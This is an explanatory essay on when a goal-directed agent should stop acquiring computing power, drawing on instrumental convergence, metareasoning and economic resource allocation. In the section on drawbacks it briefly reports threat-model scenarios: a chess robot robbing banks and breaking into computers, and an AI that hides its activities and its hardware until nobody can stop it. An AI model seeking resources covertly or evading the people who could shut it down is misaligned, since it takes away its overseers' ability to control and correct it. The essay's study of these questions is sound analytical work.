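# When a goal-directed agent should stop acquiring computing power and act

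## Why an agent would want more computing power, and what it gives up to get it

An agent can usually pursue its goal better with more computing power, because it can compare more plans before choosing one, predict their results more accurately and work on more things at once. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, predicted from such observations that an advanced artificial intelligence will tend to seek more resources, including computers, almost whatever its goal is. But building computers takes time and uses energy and material that could have gone into the goal itself, and other people may object to it. An agent that only built computers would never use them to pursue its goal.

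Most of the tools for deciding when to stop acquiring computing power come from decision theory and economics. "Hardware" below means durable computing machinery, including its power supply and cooling, but not the computations that run on it.

### The basic ideas

The agent in these arguments is nearly always an *expected-utility maximizer*. It assigns a numerical utility to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5 units, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker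 stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. The order of an agent's preferences is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. Likewise, we cannot tell whether an agent will build computers just from knowing that it would rather have more of them than fewer.

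Omohundro (2007), in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gave the usual reason for assuming that an agent maximizes expected utility, which is that any other kind of agent can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. Bostrom found arguments of this kind less convincing, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but sets out four standing challenges to it, including infinite or unbounded value and aversion to risk. The maximizer is therefore an idealization, but it is useful here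 because the prediction of endless acquisition is mostly a prediction about maximizers.

A *final goal* is something that an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something that it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For a family driving to the seaside, the seaside is the final goal and a full tank is an instrumental one. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some of their instrumental goals, and motorists illustrate this too, in an example from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book of that name: drivers have all sorts of destinations, but almost all of them stop for fuel. (They also stop fuelling. Nobody fills the back seat with jerrycans for a trip to the shops.)

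In economics, the *opportunity cost* of using a resource is the value of the best alternative given up. Someone who spends a night at the cinema gives up the price of the ticket and the pleasure of the book they would otherwise have read. The economist David Henderson gives the example of a student who pays $4,000 a year in tuition, with the government adding $8,000, and who could have earned $20,000 in a job. The year costs $32,000 in total, and the student bears $24,000 of it, mostly in lost wages. Room and board do not count, since the student would have to eat and sleep somewhere anyway.

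An agent that builds a data center is in much the same position as the student. It obviously gives up what it spends on chips and concrete, but it also gives up whatever it could have achieved in the meantime, which may be worth more. Electricity it would have used anyway doesn't count as something given up.

### Why almost any goal seems to favor more computation

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, so it acquires a subgoal of getting more. The argument depends little on the choice of chess. An AI that proves theorems could likewise spend money on computers to search the space of possible proofs, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning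 that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom prefers to speak of instrumental reasons, because "drive" suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns without feeling any urge to do so. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes better reasoning, and also physical resources, which a technologically advanced agent could turn into computers.

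Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the "therefore" in that last step. He separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The chess robot has no such concerns, and Omohundro does expect it to rob banks. But even the robot has a reason not to pursue everything useful, because every hour or dollar it puts into computers is one it does not put into playing chess.

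Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is friendlier to the thesis. He works with agents whose final goals an observer does not know at all, defines power by what an agent is able to bring about, and finds that power is indeed a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves a limit on this result. For many pairs of options, no suitable notion of power ranks one above the other until one knows what the agent wants. A choice between some progress on the goal today and a bigger computer next year looks like it could easily be such a pair, since the bigger computer cannot deliver anything today. (Tarsney adds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good shot at near-absolute power.)

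### Thinking, building and acting

An agent with a goal can think for longer on the hardware it already has, acquire more hardware, or act on the goal. Similarly, a carpenter making a table can measure the wood again, buy a better saw, or start cutting. Talk of an agent "wanting more computation" tends to blur these three options together.

Thinking for longer takes time and some electricity, and mainly produces an answer to the question at hand. Acquiring hardware takes more resources at the outset, but the hardware lasts and can help with every later decision. Both are useful to the agent only because they help it act. Improving its own software counts here as thinking, because it gets better results from the same machines. As Omohundro notes, an efficiency improvement requires resources only once and benefits the system for the rest of its life, which makes it a serious alternative to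 buying more machines.

An agent can acquire far more computing power than its goal requires. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and decides to consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The hypothesis now has a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with the AI model Claude and announced it on November 20, 2026. Although the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, finding it took far less computing power than Minsky's machine would have built. The machine could hardly have known this beforehand, and that kind of ignorance is a large part of what makes it hard to decide when to stop.

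Omohundro treated the choice between thinking and acting as an ordinary economic decision, in which a system has to divide its resources between doing its task and working out how best to do it. Deciding how much to think also takes thought, but he argued that this does not lead to an infinite regress, because at some point taking an action has a higher expected utility than thinking about taking it.

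Omohundro also gives a rule for dividing up hardware. If two programs share a fixed amount of memory S, and the first gets s units, their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s). The total running time is lowest when one more unit of memory would speed up either program by the same amount, so T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s). If one program would gain more than the other, moving a unit to it would reduce the total. This assumes that each extra unit helps a program less than the one before, which he thinks is typical. He calls the general version the resource balance principle and applies it to the number and type of processors, the amount of memory, the distribution of power and the removal of heat.

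The memory example doesn't show how big S should be. To work that out, we have to treat the goal as another use of resources, alongside processors and cooling, and count the benefits a durable machine will bring in later years. The example includes neither, because it only covers how to divide a fixed stock of memory today.

### Two uses for a computer

It also matters whether the agent would use the hardware to make better decisions or to achieve its goal directly. Bostrom mentions both uses when he suggests that a superintelligence, an AI far better at reasoning than any human, could use extra computing resources to run itself faster and for longer, or to create simulated lives and civilizations. For an agent that values simulated lives in themselves, running the simulations achieves the goal directly. The same is true of calculation for another of his imaginary agents, which wants only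 to calculate the decimals of pi.

The value of hardware for decision-making has an upper limit. If the walker with the original utilities gets a perfect weather forecast for free, she takes the umbrella only when rain is coming, and her expected utility rises from 5 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast is worth 2 units to her, and no supercomputer can be worth more if it only helps with this decision. A forecast that would not change what she does is worth nothing to her, a point Bostrom makes about information in general.

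The pi calculator faces no such ceiling, at least if it values the billionth digit as much as the first. Many agents would fall somewhere in between. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Computers can help it design better factories and avoid mistakes, but they don't count toward its goal, and once the factories are nearly as good as they can be, more computation helps little. The chess robot is harder to classify because choosing moves is a large part of playing chess. More hardware could let it choose better moves or play more games at the same time, and how much it gains from each depends on how strong its play already is.

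The claim that "almost any goal favors more computation" covers goals that would give an agent very different reasons to keep building. An argument that decision-making runs into diminishing returns barely applies to an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. That agent still gives something up by building, though, because a machine making chips is not calculating digits.

### What the agent gives up

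The convergence thesis allows for drawbacks to acquiring computing power. Bostrom wrote that when knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire, or require extra storage and processing, "an agent might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence". His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Even a *singleton*, his word for an agent with no significant rivals or opposition, might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, or because the benefits wouldn't justify the resources needed to develop it. But he expected that a sufficiently advanced agent would have to give up so little for further resources that it might keep acquiring them indefinitely. The disagreement is therefore about how large the drawbacks are, and four of them need a closer look.

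Delay is the most obvious drawback of acquiring more computing power, because the goal waits while the agent builds. An agent that has to deliver a result by Friday will care a great deal about this delay, while one that counts paperclips over the whole future may hardly care at all. But even a very patient agent has some reason to hurry because, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes, a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. Time can also favor building, however. Omohundro points out that a system can use resources for longer if it gets them sooner, so an agent that is going to build at all has a reason to start early.

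Acquiring computing power also takes materials and effort that the agent could have put directly toward its goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, the agent can't use steel for them while it is in a server rack, and engineers who are designing a power plant aren't designing anything else. The agent loses least when it can later take the hardware apart and reuse it, and most when it uses up something it can't replace.

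An agent that acquires computing power also risks detection and resistance. This risk differs from the other drawbacks because the agent may lose nothing or lose everything. Breaking into computers and robbing banks, as the chess robot does, attracts attention, and so does a very large data center. People who notice may shut the agent down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about as confident in instrumental convergence as any source, but it describes an AI that hides its activities, and perhaps makes do with a fixed amount of hardware for a while, until nobody can stop it. Waiting quietly is also dangerous, though, if somebody else is about to build a competing AI.

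Finally, the agent may lose control of what it builds. Omohundro (2009), in his *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that a system that slightly changes its goals while improving itself might behave badly, judged by its original goals, for the rest of its existence. Bales and colleagues report a stronger claim by Peter Salib, who argues that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successors and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. Adding processors to run the same program seems fairly safe in this respect, but the danger grows when the new hardware runs new systems that make their own decisions.

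An agent that already has some computing power has to decide at what point getting more stops being worth what it gives up. The benefit of each additional unit of hardware depends on how much the agent has, what it would use the hardware for and how long it expects to keep it. The drawbacks depend on what else the agent could be doing and who might be watching.

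## The value of one more computation

Suppose for now that the agent can't get more hardware. It has one machine, which costs something to run, and only has to decide how long to think before acting. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and their results include a limit on how much thinking a rational agent can expect to do.

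### From information to computation

Ronald Howard proposed in 1966 that an observation is worth the expected improvement in the decision made after seeing it. This is how the walker with the umbrella could value a perfect forecast at 2 units. In 1968 James Matheson applied the same reasoning to calculation. A calculation brings in no new evidence, since its result already follows from what the agent knows. But no real agent has worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so the result may still change what it does. I. J. Good independently had much the same idea while considering how a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the subject back to these three. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz developed the idea for urgent medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used it to control a program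 that played Othello.

Good also gave names to two standards of rationality. An agent with "Type I" rationality makes the choice that decision theory recommends, however long it takes to find, while one with "Type II" rationality takes the cost of thinking into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned the Type II idea into a formula. When the benefits and costs of thinking simply add up, the expected value of a computation is

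EVC = [Σ p(v′ | r′) · uₒ(v′) − uₒ(v)] − [uᵢ(r′) − uᵢ(r)]

Here v describes the agent's current answer, and v′ describes an answer it might have after more computing. The time and memory it has used are r before the computation and r′ after it. The function uₒ gives the utility of acting on an answer, and uᵢ gives the utility lost by using the resources. The left-hand bracket is how much the agent expects its choice to improve, averaged over the possible results, and the right-hand bracket is the utility lost to the extra time and memory. The agent should stop and act when no available computation has a value above zero.

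Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator at once. If she isn't, putting her on one could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. A program estimates the probability of respiratory failure as a range, which it narrows as it runs. On a computer of the time, the range halved about every 36 seconds. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability is above some threshold. Once the whole range lies on one side of that threshold, more computation has no value because it can't change the decision, even though the estimate is still imprecise.

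Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated the best stopping time for an answer that improves quickly at first and then levels off. Its quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), and each second of delay reduces its value by c, so the net value is highest at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value drops from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act immediately, because delay reduces the value at least as fast as thinking adds to it.

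None of this gives the agent a reason to seek information for its own sake. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2027) shows that a more informative computation can be worth much less than a less informative one. Suppose the right decision depends on a fair coin and on a switch that is on with probability 10%. The agent loses 0.02 if it guesses the coin wrongly and 1 if it guesses the switch wrongly. Looking at the coin gives the agent more information (1 bit, against about 0.47 for the switch) but reduces its average loss by only 0.01, while looking at the switch reduces it by 0.1. By changing the numbers, Tuisov can make the value of the more informative computation an arbitrarily small fraction of the other's.

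There is a connection in the other direction. Tuisov proves that a computation which provides very little information about what matters can't be worth much, as long as the possible losses have a limit. Before counting its price, a computation also can't have negative value, because the agent can always ignore the result. (This leaves aside cases in which other people react to what the agent knows.)

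### A limit on how much to think

Hay and colleagues study an agent that has to choose one of several options without knowing their utilities, U₁ to Uₖ, which all lie between 0 and 1. It can run computations, such as simulations of what would happen if it took a particular option, and each of these costs c. After every result it updates its estimates, and then it either runs another computation or stops and takes the option that looks best. If it has run N computations by the time it stops, the value of its policy (its rule for what to compute and when to stop) is

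V = E[utility of the chosen option − cN]

where E means the expected value. N is uncertain beforehand because the agent may stop early if the first results are clear and carry on if they are mixed.

Choosing the next computation resembles a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play, and Go programs have used algorithms designed for the gambler's problem to choose their simulations. Hay and colleagues argue that these algorithms are poorly suited to that use. The gambler loses money on every bad pull, but a simulated disaster does the agent no more harm than a simulated success, so the agent is freer to explore options that seem poor. The algorithms also have no rule for when to stop.

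The main result is their Theorem 5. It limits the expected number of computations under the best policy:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The *value of perfect information* is how much the agent's expected utility would rise if it learned everything relevant before choosing. The proof starts from the fact that the agent can always stop at once and take the option that looks best now, so the best policy is worth at least as much as that. The policy's value is the expected utility of the option the agent ends up choosing, minus c times E[N], the utility it expects to use up on computing. The expected utility of that choice can't be higher than it would be with perfect information. So c times E[N] can't be larger than the value of perfect information, and dividing by c gives the theorem.

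Suppose a perfect forecast is worth 2 units to the walker and each run of a weather model lowers her utility by 0.1. She should expect to do at most 20 runs on average before she leaves the house. If the stakes were ten times as large, the limit would be 200, since it depends only on the ratio of the stakes to the loss per run. The theorem also implies that the agent will stop with probability one, because a policy with an infinite expected number of computations has an infinite expected loss.

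The limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that perfect information has a finite value, which is always true when utilities lie between 0 and 1 but could be false for an agent with unbounded utility. The second is that computations matter only because they improve a choice. The agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi violates the second assumption because computing is its goal.

### One known option and one unknown

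Suppose the agent can take an option that succeeds half the time, or another whose success rate could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Without thinking, it expects 0.5 from either option. If it knew the second option's success rate, it would take that option whenever the rate was above one half. The rate is above one half with probability 0.5 and then averages 0.75, so the agent would expect 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Knowing the rate is therefore worth 0.125. (Knowing in advance whether the next attempt would succeed is worth more, 0.25, but no number of simulations can provide that.)

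If each simulation subtracts c = 0.001 from the agent's result, Theorem 5 implies that the agent should run at most 0.125/c = 125 simulations on average. For this kind of problem, Hay and colleagues also prove an absolute limit of 0.25/c − 3 = 247 simulations (Theorem 10). After n simulations, one more can improve the agent's expected result by at most 0.25/(n + 3) before c is subtracted, because each new success or failure shifts an estimate based on many simulations less than one based on few. At n = 247 this maximum improvement equals c. From then on, no simulation can add more than it subtracts, and a series of simulations gains only the sum of what each one adds, so the agent stops.

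If the deduction for each simulation falls to a tenth of its original size, the limit on the average rises to 1,250 and the absolute limit to 2,497. The agent does far less than ten times as much thinking, however, because the first few simulations provide most of the benefit. If the agent commits in advance to an odd number n of simulations, the expected improvement is 0.125 × (n + 1)/(n + 2). One simulation therefore captures two thirds of the value of knowing the rate, and nine capture 91%. At the original deduction of 0.001, nine is the best number to commit to, with a net gain of about 0.105.

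The best flexible policy must do at least as well as this, so the expected utility it loses to computation can't be more than 0.125 − 0.105, or about 0.02. This limits the agent to at most about 20 simulations on average, well below the 125 allowed by Theorem 5.

| | Price 0.001 | Price 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the expected number (Theorem 5) | 125 | 1,250 |
| Absolute limit (Theorem 10) | 247 | 2,497 |
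| Best number to fix in advance | 9 | 33 |
| Net gain from that number | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| Tighter limit on the expected number | about 20 | about 69 |

When the price of a computation falls tenfold, the best fixed number of computations rises less than fourfold, so the agent spends less in total. The net gain cannot exceed 0.125 even if computation is free, so very cheap computation is only a modest benefit to an agent that needs to make just this one decision.

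### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

To calculate the exact value of a computation, an agent has to consider everything it might do afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines this value as the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing used in the whole sequence. This is hard to calculate, so most practical methods treat each computation as if it were the last. The agent estimates whether running one more simulation and then choosing immediately would improve its choice enough to justify the computing it uses.

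Looking only one step ahead works badly in the example above. If the first simulation succeeds, the agent's estimate of the unknown option rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so it now prefers that option. If a second simulation fails, the estimate falls back to 1/2, which only ties with the known option. If the second succeeds, the agent prefers the unknown option more strongly. Neither result would improve its choice, so a second simulation has no value on its own. The same is true if the first simulation fails. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops after one simulation, however little each simulation subtracts from its payoff. If each subtracts 0.001, the agent gains about 0.082 overall, whereas committing to nine simulations would have gained 0.105.

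Hay and colleagues show that the one-step agent may stop computing too early but never continues when the optimal agent would stop. In their tests with 25 options, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so further reducing the penalty for each computation did not improve its results. They did better with a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time.

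Callaway and colleagues tested their method against the one-step rule on a task where a program predicted one of two outcomes. The program could look at up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering, with a penalty for each. Their method learns to estimate the value of a computation from its one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty. It came within about 5% of the best possible performance at every penalty level, and it beat the one-step rule by 20% on average over the levels at which the best policy would look at more than one piece of evidence.

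Looking one step ahead is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. But Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) point out in *Stop! Planner Time* that real algorithms rarely behave this way. A program that plans a robot's route may make small improvements for a while and then suddenly find a different way around an obstacle.

Still, a crude rule for stopping can be much better than none. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald admitted that the one-step assumption doesn't hold in general, yet the Othello program they built on it soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues later built a Go program that stopped simulating when more simulations seemed unlikely to change its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, it won up to 64%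 of its games against a program that used the gambler's algorithm.

### When the best policy thinks for a very long time

The limit in Theorem 5 applies to the average, and some problems have no absolute limit like the 247 above. Hay and colleagues give a simple case. The known option again succeeds half the time, but now the agent knows that the other option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Its beliefs depend only on how many more successes than failures it has seen. When the two counts are equal, it has the same beliefs and faces the same decision as at the start.

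If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the two counts are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, a slip that doesn't affect their point.) About one agent in 3,300 will therefore still be undecided after 20 simulations. By then its simulations have lowered its utility by 0.10, more than the 0.083 that perfect information would have added to its expected utility at the outset, but it should still continue.

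A rational agent can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, though many people would expect otherwise. The agent can't recover the computation it has already used. If it was right to run the first simulation, it is right to run the twenty-first, because nothing relevant has changed. The agent has been unlucky, since it had good reason at the start to expect to need far less computation. Thinking for an extremely long time is therefore not enough to show that an agent has made a mistake, although a policy that often led to such long computations would be a bad one.

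### Deciding how long to decide

All of this leaves out the computation that metareasoning itself uses. An agent working out whether another simulation is worthwhile could also ask whether *that* computation is worthwhile, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this Hamlet's problem. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) goes further and objects that metareasoning doesn't even simplify the agent's task, because choosing the best way to think is another optimization problem, typically harder than the original.

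In the example of the known and unknown options, with a penalty of 0.001 per simulation, the agent can find the optimal policy by making a table of every combination of successes and failures it might see in up to 247 simulations and working backwards through it. The agent would be filling in about 31,000 entries to manage a process that takes around 20 simulations or fewer. That makes sense only if a simulation takes far longer than a table entry, such as an hour compared with a microsecond, or if the same kind of decision comes up many times.

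Omohundro replies that at some point it is better to act. This seems right, because if every level of thought uses resources and the stakes are finite, an agent that keeps adding levels forever does worse than one that acts. He adds that the economic model determines how much thinking about thinking is worthwhile. But that doesn't mean the agent can find the right amount without using too many resources.

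Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* how hard it can be to decide which computations are worth doing. For example, a newspaper company might have a few hours of computer time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and know exactly how much money each hour would save in each city. With five hours, its best plan might be to spend three on one city and two on another, but with six, to spend them all on the third. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up the time is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Choosing which of several options to evaluate is at least as hard, even if the agent can test each option only once.

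Choosing the order in which to ask questions can be even harder. In another of their examples, a robot at the edge of a gap must find out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for two tests, it should first drop a small object and listen for it to land. The robot can never identify the gap from this test alone, so if it looked only one step ahead, it would give the test no value.

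These results don't refute Omohundro. They concern the worst cases, and dividing up time is easy when returns diminish steadily. Conitzer and Sandholm also study agents with a fixed amount of thinking time, leaving agents that lose some utility with each computation to later work, and they say they aren't arguing against metareasoning. But given these results, Omohundro's reply doesn't guarantee that a rational agent will stop at the right moment. The agent will stop, but probably somewhat too early or too late.

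Lin, Kolobov and colleagues show in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that, for a broad class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning. But their method may require solving the whole planning problem before deciding whether more planning is worthwhile, and they conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical.

In practice, the regress ends with a rule that the agent follows without evaluating it. Horvitz and Breese use a simple formula at the top level and include its small, constant running time in the total computing time. *Defeasible Decisions* accepts that the highest level won't be optimal. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose judging the agent's program as a whole instead of each episode of thinking. The best program is the one that performs best on the available machine over all the situations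 it will face, and it may well contain crude rules of thumb.

This moves the hard work to the designer, who does it once, in advance. A self-improving AI would be its own designer and would have to do this work itself, but it could use the results in every later decision.

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) report in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that there is still no exact method that works in general. They train a program to decide when to plan and when to act. The training takes effort beforehand, but each later decision then takes little computation. They also drop the assumption that every computation has the same downside. A robot crossing a radioactive area, for instance, should stop to plan where the radiation is low and keep moving where it is high.

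Systems built on language models face the same choice when they decide how much to reason before answering. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly chooses what to compute next. The paper reports better results in every comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. The agent also used more of its budget, which would be consistent with simpler agents tending to stop too early.

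However, the models' own estimates of what a problem is worth seem poor. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared budget among several questions, the number of points each question carries has only a weak effect on the split. A rational agent would respond to the points as readily as to the penalty for computation, because doubling the points has the same effect on its decision as halving the penalty.

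## From the value of thinking to the value of hardware

A computer helps with many decisions over its lifetime, so an agent considering a new one has to compare the price with the total it would gain across those decisions.

### Adding up the decisions

Suppose the agent expects to make n decisions during the life of a new machine. Let Gᵢ be the amount by which the machine raises its expected utility in decision i, after subtracting the electricity used. The machine's value for decision-making is then

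W = G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ ≤ VPI₁ + VPI₂ + … + VPIₙ

where VPIᵢ is the value of perfect information for decision i. No machine can improve a decision by more than perfect information would, so Gᵢ can't be larger than VPIᵢ.

In the example with one known and one unknown option, knowing the success rate was worth 0.125 units of utility. A computer, however fast it is, can therefore be worth at most 125 units to an agent that will make a thousand decisions like that, and at most 0.125 to an agent that will make only one.

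The hardware's price has to be converted into the same units using its opportunity cost, which is what the money would add if spent directly on the goal. If each dollar spent that way would add 0.5 units, the thousand decisions can justify at most $250 of hardware.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) makes a similar point about buying the result of a computation. Its agent has to say whether a number is prime, and it is certain to earn 10 if someone tells it the answer first. If its best current method would earn it about 1, being told is worth about 9. The better its current method, the less the answer is worth.

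Better computers also bring diminishing returns. When each simulation subtracts 0.001 from its payoff, the agent with the unknown option can already gain about 0.105 of the possible 0.125 per decision, so no new machine can add more than about 20 units over a thousand decisions. If the agent fixes the number of simulations in advance, a machine that cuts the deduction per simulation to a tenth adds about 13 units over those decisions, and a further tenfold cut adds about 5.

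The ceiling holds even if what the agent learns in one decision helps with the next, because perfect information would already include it. But the ceiling depends on earlier choices not changing the later options. Chess moves do change them, so the chess robot should treat a whole game as one decision and use the value of perfect information for the game.

The ceiling can still be high, because it rises in proportion to the number of decisions and the stakes of each. An agent that expects to make trillions of important decisions could justify an enormous amount of hardware. If it expects to make infinitely many and cares equally about all of them, there may be no ceiling.

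### Cases that test the ceiling

Bostrom's sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after cementing itself to a rock, seems to fit the ceiling neatly. The larva has to choose where to settle, and once it has settled for life it will never face that decision again. A brain uses energy, so keeping one makes sense only if the remaining decisions are worth enough. (Bostrom adds that academics sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

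*Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) compared the proteins of swimming, newly settled and metamorphosing larvae. The larva has fewer than 100 neurons, and most of them disappear, but the animal builds an adult nervous system in their place. It replaces hardware suited to swimming with hardware suited to filtering seawater. The sum W should therefore include only decisions that the particular machine can help with.

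A colonial sea squirt may be a better illustration. *Contributions from both the brain and the vascular network guide behavior* describes an earlier count in which each adult's brain grew to about 900 neurons and then shrank over the last four days of the animal's short life, while its response to touch weakened. An animal with fewer decisions ahead has less use for a brain, although the shrinkage could also just be part of dying.

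Computation that discovers new options can be worth more than the ceiling. Suppose the walker, while thinking about the weather, remembers a folding umbrella that fits in her pocket. She can now stay dry with her hands free in any weather, so her expected utility rises from 5 to 10. That gain of 5 exceeds the 2 units that a perfect forecast was worth to her.

The ceiling would be correct if we counted every plan the agent might ever think of as an option from the start, but it would be nearly useless because nobody can list those plans. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out that much of today's technology would have looked like magic in the eleventh century, when nobody had imagined it. Anyone estimating how much hardware is worth to a superintelligence is in a similar position. A looser limit holds, but only if the agent's utility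 has a maximum. In that case, no machine can be worth more than the difference between the utility of the best possible outcome and the utility the agent expects now.

For the agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi, the ceiling applies only to W. This agent values the digits a computer produces for their own sake, so a machine twice as fast is about twice as good for it.

The upper limit on the value of hardware is lower when some of the relevant facts can be learned only by experiment. Perfect information for the walker includes whether it will rain, but she can't learn that from a computer with no weather observations. Without new data, hardware is worth at most as much as knowing everything that follows from what the agent has already observed.

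How much this matters varies a lot between fields. Yudkowsky observes that theoretical mathematics advances about as fast as mathematicians can think, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be limited by telescope time. He also notes that most laboratories shut down at night so that researchers can sleep. Nobody would leave instruments idle if they were the bottleneck, so in most fields the bottleneck is probably the researchers' thinking. But this applies to human researchers, and instruments could become the bottleneck once thinking is abundant. An AI could respond by investing in better instruments, though Yudkowsky admits that these take longer to build than a new algorithm takes to write.

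### Dividing resources between hardware, software and action

Omohundro's resource balance principle, which he used to divide memory between two programs, also applies to all of an agent's resources. At the optimum, the last unit of resources given to each use adds the same expected utility. He compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal. He thinks the same principle explains the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs.

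Suppose the agent has a budget B and spends h on hardware, s on software and a on direct action, with h + s + a = B. As with the memory, it can't gain by moving a unit from one use to another when

∂U/∂h = ∂U/∂s = ∂U/∂a

where ∂U/∂h is the expected utility added by one more unit of spending on hardware, and likewise for the others. If even the first unit of something adds less than this common value, the agent shouldn't buy any of it. For hardware and software, the added utility includes help with all later decisions, whereas many direct actions pay off only once.

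For example, suppose the agent's result is U = h^0.2 × s^0.2 × a^0.6, where h, s and a are the amounts it spends on hardware, software and direct action. Doubling h alone improves the result by 15%, and doubling a alone improves it by 52%. With a budget of 100, the best division is 20 for hardware, 20 for software and 60 for action. If the agent instead spends 60 on hardware and 20 on action, its result falls by 36%, and if it spends everything on hardware, its result is zero.

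With a budget a thousand times larger, the best shares stay the same. The agent then buys a thousand times as much hardware, but it still spends only a fifth of its budget that way. So an agent can keep acquiring hardware for as long as its income grows and spend most of its resources on its goal throughout. (The example covers one period's budget. It doesn't show when an agent that can reinvest what it earns should switch from building to acting.)

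An agent with good algorithms also gains more from extra hardware, and an agent with a lot of hardware gains more from an improved algorithm. Yudkowsky gives the example of a million-dollar innovation that makes everything a company does 1% better, which is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

### Whether the returns diminish

In that example, each extra unit of hardware helps less than the one before. Yudkowsky argues that returns may diminish much less when an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He compares this process to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. The reaction leveled off when k was below 1 but doubled every two minutes when k was 1.0006. An AI that reinvests its thinking might likewise get back less or more than it puts in.

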